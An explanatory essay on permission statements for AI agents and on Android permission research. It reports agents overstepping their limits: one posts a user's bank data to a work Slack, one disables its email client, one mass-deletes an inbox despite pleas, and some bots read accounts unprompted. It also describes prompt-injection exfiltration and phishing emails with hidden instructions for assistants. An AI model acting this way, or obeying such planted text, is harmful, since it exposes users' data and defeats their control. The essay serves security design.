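# Telling users and administrators what an AI agent is permitted to do

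## What it means for an agent to hold a permission

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions with limited human direction. It acts through tools, each of which is a single operation such as "send email" or "delete file". To reach somebody's mailbox or bank account, the agent also needs a connector, which links it to an outside account or service. That service usually grants access in named units called scopes, such as "read mail". Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a recent count of tens of thousands of MCP servers.

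A permission is authority to perform a kind of action on a kind of resource, such as reading the mail in one inbox or posting in one chat channel. Vendors, app stores and software developers publish accounts of what their programs can do. Any such account is a permission statement, whether people or programs read it. Writing an accurate one for an agent is harder than it looks, and a small mishap in autumn 2026 shows why.

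### A read-only agent that posted bank balances

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent with Grok Bot, a product that gives each customer a team of AI agents. The agent was to write a monthly report on Mac's own bank accounts, and he limited it to read-only access. The report was for him alone, and the agent was supposed to deliver it in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he kept with his agents. On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to an "Exec-team" channel in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The head of product wrote to Mac, assuming he had meant to post the company's bank balance, but the report showed Mac's personal balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. Mac described the incident in Business Insider in October 2026, and *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton,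 2026) retells it.

Mac had connected his work Slack account to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could post in Slack too. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak, which involved no attacker, to a cloud computer the agents shared. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok Bot, had advertised that arrangement as a strength. Its launch announcement of 11 August, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), presents Bots that share a cloud computer, sign in to the customer's tools and pass context to one another.

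The bank connector was read-only, so no request sent through it could have moved money. But the agent as a whole was not read-only, because it could write to Slack. It may also have been able to make payments, since Mac afterwards disconnected payments along with Google, calendars and banking.

OpenAI gives a similar assurance to people who link a bank account to ChatGPT. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes it as saying that ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. This can all be true even if another connector sends the balances somewhere else.

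Cybernews ran Ancell's story under the remark that Mac should have read the fine print, but it isn't clear which fine print would have helped. A careful reader of the August announcement could have worked out the danger by remembering which other agent had access to Slack and connecting that with the passage on the shared computer, though that is a lot to ask of someone setting up a monthly budget report.

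### Five things that people call permissions

People use the word "permission" for several different things, and sometimes they mean what the model is able to do. But being able to compose a valid bank transfer does not give a model the authority to make one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes in its notation between everything an agent is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and environment, and the ceiling of authority that the user declares. Giving the agent a job title does not raise that ceiling. Instructions to the model, such as Mac's order to report only to him, may steer it, but they do not by themselves create an enforced limit.

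Others mean the tools available to the agent. A list of these tools can leave out much of what the agent can do. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had no tool for deleting email and, in a conflict over keeping something confidential, disabled its entire email client, an action that nobody would have thought to list. A single general tool can also allow thousands of actions. According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's latest AI fixation poses early security test* (2026), once a user installs the personal assistant Moltbot, it has full access to the computer's command line, and through that to files, browser, inbox, calendar and login credentials. "Runs commands" would be an accurate description of that tool, but users couldn't tell from it that the agent can reach their inbox or credentials.

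What an agent can do also depends on the accounts and scopes it holds, which tend to be coarse. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a user can sign an agent in with a classic personal access token that carries the scope "repo". According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent signed in to an MCP server can reach every tool on it, because there is no credential check for each tool. Scopes also don't specify a purpose, so a scope for sending mail covers both a reply to a colleague and a mass mailing to strangers.

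"Permission" can also mean a rule about which actions need a person's approval first. Such a rule is effective only to the extent that the product enforces it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set email drafting in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it created a draft without asking.

Finally, people who say an agent is not permitted to do something may mean that a technical barrier blocks it. A bank's server can reject any request to move money, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) can cut the agent off from the network. The simplest barrier is to withhold a credential. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this should keep working as agents grow more capable, because even an agent that reasons very well cannot misuse a credential that is not in the system. Mac seems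 to have had a barrier at the bank, but at Slack he had only an instruction.

### Declared, granted, effective and used

An action here is an operation on a particular resource, such as "post in the channel Exec-team". Four sets of actions are worth distinguishing.

- D, the declared set: the actions that the vendor's permission statement lists.
- G, the granted set: the actions that a user or an administrator has authorised, by clicking Allow on a consent screen, choosing a setting or writing a rule.
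- E, the effective set: everything the agent could do now, given all its tools, accounts, scopes and technical limits together.
- U, the used set: the actions that the agent has performed over some period.

Working out E requires checking several systems. For example, when an app acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft limits it to what both the app's scopes and the user's own rights allow.

Imagine an office assistant with connectors for mail, calendar and chat. The vendor's web page lists six actions: reading mail, drafting replies, reading the calendar, creating events, booking meeting rooms, and posting in one chat channel that the customer picks. During set-up, the customer clicks Allow on a screen that bundles drafting mail with sending it. The chat service can't limit access to a single channel, so the assistant's login works in every channel the customer belongs to. The customer's employer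 blocks outside software from booking rooms. In its first month, the assistant reads mail, drafts replies, reads the calendar and posts in the chosen channel.

| Action | D | G | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Draft a reply | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send mail | no | yes | yes | no |
| Read the calendar | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Create an event | yes | yes | yes | no |
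| Book a meeting room | yes | yes | no | no |
| Post in the chosen channel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Post in any other channel | no | no | yes | no |

E minus D is undisclosed power, meaning the actions the agent can take that the vendor does not list. Here it contains sending mail and posting in the other channels. The customer authorised sending mail in the small print of a consent screen. Posting in the other channels is more worrying because nobody authorised it, so it also falls in E minus G.

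Permissions in D but not in E are overclaimed, and room booking is the only one in the table. Overclaiming seems less harmful than undisclosed power, but a customer who relies on the list will turn up to a meeting with no room booked.

U minus G is the set of things the agent did without authority, so it should be empty. It is empty for the imaginary assistant, but for Mac's finance agent it contained one Slack post.

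E minus U, the unused power, is a sign of over-privilege, which means holding permissions that the task does not need. In the table, it contains sending mail, creating events and posting elsewhere. The standard for judging it is the principle of least privilege, set out by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Ordinary computing falls well short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged.

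*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that organisations settled for granting access by role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for each new task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so software could work out a fresh set of permissions each time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious about deriving permissions from a request in ordinary language, because the request may be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It also sets a more demanding goal, that least privilege should govern which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a call at all, the recipient or amount or file path in the call, how much data comes back, and what authority passes to any sub-agent. The table above covers only the coarser items on that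 list.

An unused permission suggests over-privilege but doesn't prove it. An assistant that creates one event a quarter would look over-privileged in most months. An action can also be excessive even though the agent uses it. *SkillScope* (2026) studies skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that an agent loads for a kind of job. One of its examples is a skill that analyses a code repository. Collecting details of the host computer and sending them to an outside address is fine if the user asked for a report that requires both, but over-privileged if the user asked for less. Measuring over-privilege therefore requires looking at the task as well as the software.

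U can also be hard to observe. NewCore, a company that sells a control point for AI agents, gave Grok Bot to its staff and watched the traffic. Heaton reports that over five days, two bots sent 31 requests to read from their owners' work accounts, including email and Slack, while no one was talking to either bot. One owner had declined a morning check-in four times. None of the requests appeared in the bot's chat history, and they reached no data only because NewCore held each one for approval and no one approved them. Grok Bot's maker told NewCore that background check-ins were a built-in feature, and on 12 November it added a setting for administrators to turn them off.

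### Why agents are harder to describe than apps

A conventional app follows code that its developers wrote in advance, so an expert can at least inspect when it will use each permission. An agent's model instead picks actions at run time. Michael and Roesner point to three properties of agents that make permissions harder than in older software: they behave nondeterministically, have an arbitrary range of actions, and cannot cleanly separate instructions from data.

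In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot) suddenly began mass-deleting messages in the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, while she pleaded with it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). A permission statement that listed "delete mail" would have been accurate, but it would not have specified when the agent would delete mail or how much.

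Tools also change, often without anything appearing to break. Developers consider an update compatible if every old call still works, so adding an optional field to a tool counts as compatible. If the imaginary assistant's chat tool gains an optional "also send to" field, it keeps its name and description but can now reach people it could not reach before. *SchemaCaps* (2026) addresses this kind of unnoticed expansion, whether it comes from a careless developer adding a feature or a malicious one waiting until users have given permission. It ties each grant to a digital fingerprint of the inputs the tool accepted at the time, and the program that runs the agent allows a call only if the inputs and their values fall within the grant. A permission statement written in prose is not tied to the tool's inputs, so it goes out of date without anyone noticing.

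The hardest thing to put in a list is what tools can do together. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. According to the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, language models follow instructions in the text they read, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. An attacker who controls such text can therefore get the agent to read something private and send it away. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, an MCP server for calendars and a tool that runs code. Attackers are trying related tricks by email. Heaton cites phishing messages with hidden text for AI assistants, one of which told the assistant to add a fake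 priority task to change a supplier's bank details.

The imaginary assistant can read two private sources, mail and the calendar, and can put text in front of other people in four ways: a sent email, an event with guests, a post in the chosen channel and a post in any other channel. That makes eight routes by which private information can leave, and the table lists none of them. Connecting a read-only bank account raises the number to twelve. A list of single actions therefore understates E, which should also include sequences of actions. According to the MCP blog, the risk belongs to the whole session and no single server can account for it; whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent has. Mac's agent leaked private data without the untrusted text, because it had access to the data, an outlet and two channels with nearly the same name.

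### Who reads a permission statement, and what to ask of it

The person who uses the agent can refuse to connect an account, connect a less sensitive one or change a setting. They need to know the consequences of connecting it, such as "this agent can post your bank balance at work". An administrator manages everybody's accounts and can approve or block an agent for the whole organisation, narrow its scopes or look for access that nobody recognises. A list of scopes and account holders is more useful for that job than a well-written sentence.

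Software can also read a permission statement, and unlike a person, it can do so on every call. The program that runs the agent can require confirmation before a destructive action or hide risky tools from the model, and MCP has optional labels to help with such decisions. The agent's own model could read the statement too. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studies whether showing a model how much power each tool has changes which one it chooses when several would do the job, and whether this adds anything to telling it to prefer the least powerful.

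For any of these readers, how much a statement is worth depends on who wrote it, who checked it, what enforces it, who reads it, and whether anyone acts differently as a result. For example, OpenAI wrote the assurance about bank accounts, and the passage that Reece quotes names nobody who checked it. Reece assumes that Plaid, which supplies the link to the bank, enforces the read-only limit, and most customers would have to assume the same. After reading the assurance, Reece still liked the idea of downloading his bank statements himself and feeding them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because that felt more transparent.

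## Android's permission list at installation

Early versions of Android are a good test case for these questions because every app came with a permission statement, the phone enforced it, and researchers studied how people responded to it.

### How the list worked

The developer of an Android app lists the permissions it requests in a manifest, a file that ships with the app. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes three threat levels. "Normal" permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, could annoy users but not harm them. "Dangerous" permissions included sending text messages and reading the contact list. The most powerful permissions, such as deleting other apps, were in practice available only to software that came with the phone, and Android ignored requests for them from other apps.

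Google's store, the Android Market, gave each app two pages. The first had the description, screenshots, reviews and a "Download" button. Pressing the button opened the second, which listed the permissions under large headings. For example, "Send SMS messages" appeared in small type under "Services that cost you money". The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

Google did not review the apps, so nobody checked whether an app needed the permissions its developer had requested. But the phone did enforce the list. An app could read the contacts only through a system process, which refused if the app lacked the permission. The check had to run there because an app could bypass any check that ran inside the app.

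In the previous section's terms, accepting the list made the granted set equal to the declared set, and enforcement kept the effective set within both. If a developer left out a permission the app needed, the app failed rather than gaining undisclosed access. However, any app could view and edit the photo library without a permission, so the list didn't disclose that access.

### Who looked at it

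In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the permission list informed users. They used a model from research on warnings, in which a person must notice, understand, believe and care about a warning before acting on it. If one step fails, the later ones don't matter. They tested only the noticing, understanding and acting steps.

In September 2011, researchers advertised an online survey inside Android apps, offering a free music download, and got 308 usable responses. When asked what they had looked at before their last app download, 17.5% of respondents ticked "permissions". That figure could be too high, since people like to seem careful, or too low, since some may not have known the word. So in October the researchers met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud, without mentioning security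 until later. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four (17%) looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew that the installation page listed them. The other ten (42%) didn't know the list existed, and two of these believed the page contained legal terms.

Two quite different methods both produced a figure of 17%, which is reassuring, but with only 24 people the 95% confidence interval is 5% to 37%. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. Around 90% of apps showed permission warnings, so people had many chances to get used to ignoring them.

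Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication*, report a lower figure from a later study by Rajivan and others, in which only 13% of participants clicked to view permissions. They seem to mean Rajivan and Camp (2016), *Influence of Privacy Attitude and Privacy Cue Framing on Android App Choices*, in which 480 people chose apps in a simulated store. However, Rajivan and Camp's *Too Much Too Late*, a manuscript that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that 77.92% of participants opened no permission across 32 app choices, so about 22% opened at least one. The two percentages may count different things. Neither is directly comparable with the 17%, because the simulated store showed everyone a page of collapsed permissions and recorded only whether they expanded an entry. Participants could have read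 the headings without clicking.

People's reports of their own reading are much less reliable. In that manuscript, 53% said they read permissions every time or almost every time. Momenzadeh and colleagues gave tablets with a working app store to 60 people recruited at a public library and a farmers' market. Almost 80% said they had at some point refused an app over its permissions. During the experiment, participants checked permissions before 7% of installations, and one person backed out of an installation.

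### What readers understood

In Felt and colleagues' survey, only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three comprehension questions (2.6%) got all three completely right. This figure is easy to misread without knowing how the test worked. Each person got three questions from a pool of eleven. Each question displayed one permission and asked what it allowed an app to do, with four possible answers plus "none of these" and "I don't know". Several answers could be right, and a response counted as correct only if the person ticked all the right ones and no wrong ones.

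The 3% is the share of people who got full marks, and it doesn't measure how many understood permissions or read them. Of the 906 individual responses, 21% were completely right and 53% included at least one right answer. Some of the marking was harsh, since the camera question required people to know that the photo library was unprotected, which nobody could have learned from the label "Take pictures". Some people also seem to have known more than others. If everyone had had the same 21% chance of getting each question right, about three people would have got full marks instead of eight.

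In the laboratory, people who explained the permissions of an app they already used got only 39% right on average. The large headings misled them more than the small print helped. One man saw the heading "Personal information" above the permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could access his passwords.

Then the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of 25 people answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose apps could not send texts, 11 thought the apps could, including one person with some experience of Android programming. He didn't know whether texting had its own permission or came with another one. To work out what an app cannot do from a list of what it can do, a reader needs to know every permission and what it covers, including those not on the screen. Any permission statement that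 lists only powers has this problem. A plain sentence such as "cannot move money" tells the reader directly, provided it is true of the whole product.

In the survey, 56.7% of respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked 25 people in the laboratory for details of such a decision, five could give them. Two of those five understood very little of what they were reading, and one could not explain a single permission correctly. Across all 25 participants, five had noticed permissions at some point and understood them fairly well, and only two of these had also cancelled an installation because of them.

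### Showing permissions before the choice

The permission list appeared only after the user had chosen an app and pressed "Download". Comparing two apps' permissions was also laborious. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (Egelman, Felt and Wagner, 2012) counts ten steps from the first search to seeing the second app's permissions, including two to go back. Perhaps people ignored the list because it came too late to be useful.

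Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, tested this with a short checklist called "Privacy Facts", which appeared on the app's main page between the description and the reviews. It had a checkbox next to each of eight types of information, and next to advertising and analytics. After a laboratory study with 20 people, they ran an online experiment with 366. Participants chose between two apps in each of six categories, one of which asked for fewer permissions. Some saw the ordinary Android list after pressing "Download", some saw the same list on the app's main page, and some saw Privacy Facts. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose the app with fewer permissions.

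| Category | Ordinary list | Same list on main page | Privacy Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Nutrition | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter client | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Privacy Facts raised the share by 11 to 28 percentage points in four categories and lowered it in two. The average gain across all six was about 9.5 points. Moving the ordinary list accounts for about 4.5 of those points, so wording and layout seem to have mattered roughly as much as position.

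Kelley and colleagues accept that brand and star ratings can outweigh or eliminate the effect. The music category included a well-known brand with 50 million downloads, and few participants in any group rejected it because of its permissions. In the flight category, the apps' ratings differed. The document-scanning result is harder to attribute to these factors, since the two apps had matching ratings and similar downloads and reviews. Participants looked at the permissions display for only 3.19 seconds on average, and four never looked at it.

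Participants chose apps for a friend, and Rajivan and Camp object that people are more cautious on others' behalf than on their own. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Gopavaram, Bhide and Camp (2020) raise the same objection. It is a fair objection to the size of the effect, since people may pay more attention to any privacy display when they feel responsible for someone else. It doesn't explain why one display did better than another, because all the groups had the same task.

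Egelman and colleagues showed 483 people in the United States four similar apps side by side, each with its price and permissions, and asked which one they would be most willing to buy. All four apps requested internet access. The cheapest, at $0.49, also requested location and audio recording, while the most expensive, at $1.99, requested neither. The researchers rotated names, icons, descriptions and screenshots among the apps so that these would not favour any one of them.

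Of the participants, 212 chose the cheapest app, 120 chose the most expensive, and 77 and 74 chose the two in between. So a quarter of them said they would pay $1.50 more for the app with the fewest permissions, but not all of them chose it for privacy. Permissions were the most common influence on those 120 people, but only 46% cited them, which is about 55 people, or 11% of the sample. Nobody bought anything, and Egelman and colleagues call their results upper bounds.

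Much of the effect disappeared when people had no other app to compare. In a second experiment, 353 Android users each saw a single $0.99 app with one of five sets of permissions and bid the compensation they would need to install and use it. The experiment used a reverse Vickrey auction, in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the next-lowest bid, so bidders gain nothing by asking for more than they want. Access to contacts raised the bids, but access to location or photos made no detectable difference, and no permission affected what people thought the app should cost in a shop. According to a note in the published version of *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, the photo permission was invented for the experiment, since real apps didn't need permission to access photos.

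Better wording alone may not do much. Benton, Camp and Garg found permissions ineffective even after they added an extra text warning, whereas an app's download count strongly affected installations. Other researchers got better results by replacing the list with a score. In Rajivan and Camp's simulated store, people who saw a privacy or risk score chose more private apps than people without one, at least for their first two picks in each category. Only people who saw padlocks and had first answered questions about privacy continued to do so for their third and fourth picks. Gopavaram and colleagues added sound, with cheers for a low-risk app and jeers for a high-risk one, and found that padlocks and sound together shifted choices towards apps that asked for fewer permissions, without slowing anyone down. But they had assigned the risk scores at random, so people were following ratings that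 had nothing to do with the apps. Users therefore depend on whoever calculates such a score to get it right.

The objection that nobody reads disclosures is therefore nearly true of the Android Market, but too strong as a general rule. Some people will use permission information if they see it while they are still choosing a product and a similar one requires fewer permissions. Someone who has already chosen an AI agent and is halfway through connecting a mailbox meets neither condition.

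### What the list did without readers

An app that hadn't declared the permission to send texts could not send them, even if nobody read the list. This restriction also limited the damage from non-malicious apps with security holes, since an attacker who took one over would get only the permissions the app already had.

Because every app's manifest declared permissions in the same vocabulary, software could also compare the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. Felt, Chin and colleagues built a program called Stowaway to do this. Google's documentation gave the permission requirements for only 78 of the operations that apps could call, so they first ran automated tests on Android and found requirements for 1,259. They then examined 940 apps, most of them among the most popular in the store, and found that about a third requested permissions their code could not use.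 A manual check of 40 apps suggested that 7% of Stowaway's warnings were false alarms.

In the main automated analysis, 56% of the over-privileged apps requested one unnecessary permission and 94% requested four or fewer, which looks more like confusion than deliberate overreach. Of the apps that asked for the camera without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. Other developers copied bad advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. So a self-declared list can overstate an app's needs for innocent reasons, and users who see unnecessary warnings get used to accepting them.

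*Android Permissions Demystified* describes two other projects that used only the permissions apps declared. A tool called Kirin checked an app's requests against security rules during installation, and another group mapped which permissions 1,100 apps tended to request. Android also used the manifest to control updates, and did not automatically install a new version that requested more permissions. This was a simple defence against apps gaining permissions unnoticed, but it gave developers a reason to request everything at the start.

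Egelman and colleagues give an example of how informative a single declared permission could be. In one survey, 73% of malicious phone software used text messaging, compared with 3% of legitimate apps. If one app in a thousand were malicious, a store of 100,000 apps would have 73 malicious apps and 2,997 legitimate ones asking to send texts. The request would be a poor reason for a user to refuse an app, because about 98% of the apps making it would be harmless. But the store could use it to choose apps for human review, and would catch 73% of the malware by examining about 3% of its apps.

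### Can a careful few protect everyone else?

Felt and colleagues suggested that the list might work even though most people ignored it. A fifth of their laboratory participants were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well. If such people wrote angry reviews of apps that asked for too much, other users could benefit without reading the list themselves, and developers would have a reason to ask for less.

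Only five of the 25 laboratory participants were careful about permissions, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. But even if it were 1%, an app with 100,000 users would have 1,000 careful ones, and a handful of reviews from them might be enough to warn others. Reviews also reach people who overlook the permission list. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they had looked at some kind of review before their last download, and 22 of the 25 laboratory participants consulted reviews while choosing. Six of the 25 said they had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports. One of these six had read about permissions in reviews without ever noticing that the installation page listed them.

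The few careful users had no way to find out whether a permission request was justified. Android didn't let them check what an app did with its permissions, and none of the knowledgeable participants had a formal technical education. Complaints about permissions may also come from people who don't understand them, since two of the five participants who had demonstrably rejected an app could barely explain the permissions they objected to. Gopavaram and colleagues say that reviews and ratings contained no usable information about whether apps had more permissions than they needed.

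The Stowaway results also count against the argument. Stowaway's sample came mostly from the store's most popular apps, which had the largest audiences and presumably many careful users, yet about a third of them asked for something they didn't need. However, a single unneeded permission to check the network connection is unlikely to prompt an angry review, and nobody knows how much developers would have asked for if the list had been secret. Gopavaram and colleagues cite a comparison of 2,600 apps that the same companies offered on Android and on Apple's iPhone, in which the iPhone versions consistently used more resources and sent out more data. At the time, Apple relied on vetting and on requests while the app was running, an approach that Android adopted from version 6.0. The comparison fits the idea that a public list restrained developers, but it is weak evidence because the two systems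 differed in many other ways.

The argument seems to depend on intermediaries having better tools than a review box. PrivacyGrade, a website by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to being such an intermediary. It combined automatic analysis of each app's code with ordinary people's opinions about whether a permission made sense, so a video-calling app could use the microphone without penalty but Angry Birds could not. That worked because everyone who installed a given version of Angry Birds got the same app with the same permissions. But two customers of one AI agent may have connected different accounts, so a warning from one may not apply to the other. A reviewer could have reported that Grok Bot's agents shared their connections, but only Shane Mac could have known that his connections included the company's Slack.

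## Android's permission requests while an app runs

In October 2015, Google stopped making Android users accept an app's whole permission list before installing the app. Only about 17% of people had looked at that list. Since Android 6, an app requests each kind of sensitive access while it is running, and the user can refuse.

### What Android 6 changed

Developers still declare permissions in the manifest, and Android still grants harmless ones, such as internet access, without a prompt. For sensitive ones, Android asks the user to allow or deny the request in a dialog. It sorts these permissions into groups, such as location, contacts and microphone, and each dialog covers one group. Users can change their answers in the phone's settings.

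Developers decide when the dialog appears. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes requests at launch from requests "in context", when the user starts a feature that needs the permission. Developers can also add a message explaining why they are asking. *Delaying Informed Consent* (Mayya and Viswanathan, 2019) describes a three-year window in which apps could stay on the old permission model and keep better access to user information.

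A well-timed request is easier to judge than a list of permissions. Someone who taps a microphone button and then sees a request for the microphone can tell what it is for. Refusing is also easier, because users no longer have to give up the app to do it.

However, people no longer see the full list of permissions when they install an app. They can still check it in the store beforehand, but they have to look for it. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) surveyed 157 Americans just after they installed apps and asked what had influenced them. Respondents mentioned permissions for only 5% of installations. Few people chose apps by their permissions under the old model either, but Kelley and colleagues had shifted some choices by putting the information next to an app's description. Android 6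 instead made permissions less visible before installation.

People can't easily guess which permissions an app will request. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*, asked people at installation which permissions they thought an app required, and compared the answers with what the app later requested. For location, people correctly predicted a request in 20% of cases, failed to predict one in 12%, and predicted one that never came in 68%. Users seem to assume that apps need nearly every permission, although some of the missing requests may have belonged to features that people never opened.

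### What apps do out of sight

Just before the change, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured how often apps used their permissions and whether users would have objected (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). They lent 36 people phones with a modified version of Android 4.1.1 that logged every permission check. The participants used them as their main phones for a week.

The phones logged 27 million checks, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. The most common check was a fairly harmless one, whether the phone had a network connection. But apps running out of sight also obtained location data about 3,900 times per person per day. Android displayed its GPS icon for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly worked out the location from mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks.

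These numbers make a dialog for every use impractical. If dialogs had appeared only when an app obtained location data, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, each person would still have seen one about every 17 seconds, day and night.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions, and asked whether they would have prevented the access. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason, given for 53% of those requests, was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing; for example, one participant didn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

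The 35% is not an estimate for all 27 million checks, because the researchers picked requests to cover a wide range of apps and permissions. Participants also didn't have to live with a broken feature after choosing to block a request. They guessed from the screenshot which permission the app had used, and were right for only 24% of the requests they then wanted to block.

Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues interpret this using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Reading the user's location fits those norms when a map is open on the screen. It may not when the same app does it at 3 a.m., but the "location" permission covers both. Knowing the person, the app and whether the app was visible improved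 their statistical model of decisions made with the screen on, but adding the type of permission did not.

This is a problem for any system that requests approval only on first use, as Android 6 does. A user who approves a map app's location request while looking at the map has also approved the app reading their location at 3 a.m. Google partly addressed this in Android 10 by adding an option to share location only while the app is in use. People in Cao and colleagues' study chose that option for two thirds of the location requests they granted on that version.

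### How people answer

Bonné and colleagues ran a survey app on participants' own phones for six weeks. The app recorded 2,676 permission decisions and asked participants about many of them right away. Participants granted 84% of requests, and 49% of participants denied at least one.

People seem to make these decisions more carefully than they did at the old installation screen. For 68% of grants, they said they wanted a feature that required the permission, and for only 10% they said they wanted the dialog to go away. The most common reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41%), that the app would probably work without it (40%), and that they could grant it later (40%).

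The last of these reasons suggests that reversibility matters mainly because users can refuse a permission knowing they can grant it later. Fewer people use it to revoke permissions they have already granted. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023) surveyed 309 phone users in the UK and found that 58% had never revoked a permission.

Right after granting a permission, people said 10% of the time that they minded the app having it. In the final survey, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the existing grants that the researchers asked about. Much of this gap could come from people learning what they had agreed to, because the final survey spelled out the consequences. For instance, the researchers asked how people would feel about an app seeing their pictures, when they had approved access to "storage", which they may have understood as permission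 to save files.

Cao and colleagues repeated the study on a larger scale, with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests, almost the same share as in 2017. The rate varied from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina, and was even higher in Hong Kong, where the sample was small. The overall rate is about half the 35% that Wijesekera and colleagues found, which would make sense if people object more freely when their answers have no effect.

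The table gives the percentage of requests people denied, by whether they had expected the request and whether the app had explained it.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at installation | 10.2% | 14.2% |
| Described afterwards as expected | 12.2% | 26.9% |
| Preceded by an explanation | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Cao and colleagues emphasise the second row, in which people denied unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones. But they waited until people had answered a request before asking whether it was expected, and someone who has just refused may be inclined to call the request surprising. The predictions avoid this problem because they came before the decision, and they show a gap of only four percentage points. Expectation probably affects denials, but by less than the second row suggests.

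### Whether a reason helps

A worse problem with the bottom row is that it omits many refusals. Many apps show their own explanation, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now", before Android's dialog appears. If the user taps "Not now", the app may never make the official request, so the refusal isn't counted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English messages. They excluded them because only 15% of apps were affected, but those are the apps that give explanations. The 7.1% represents about 128 refusals out of 1,804 explained requests. Adding the other 540 to both counts would raise it to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This estimate is crude, since the same person may tap "Not now" several times, but it means the field data can't show that explanations reduce refusals.

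Elbitar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. They built working mock-ups of 30 apps, each in four versions that varied whether the permission request came at launch or in context and whether it gave a reason. Each of 473 online participants tried four apps, one in each version, and said whether they would grant the permission. Everyone had to answer, so the results include every refusal.

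The estimated approval rate was 74% when an app requested permission at launch without giving a reason, and 92% when it made the request in context and gave a reason. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of approval by 2.7, while asking in context multiplied them by 1.5. People also felt better informed when they had seen a reason, particularly if the request came at launch, when they had little other information.

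Participants may have felt informed, but when the researchers asked them what the reason had said, only 49% of answers were correct. And 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the reason, though on Android the app's developer writes it. The researchers had written the experiment's reasons to match the apps, but nobody guarantees that the reasons in real apps are accurate. Elbitar and colleagues examined 2,569 requests in popular apps and found reasons for only 16% of them. About half of those reasons said little more than that the app required the permission. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong.

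A higher approval rate benefits developers, but it benefits users only if the reason given for the request is true. Neither study tested whether people can spot a false reason.

### Messages to developers

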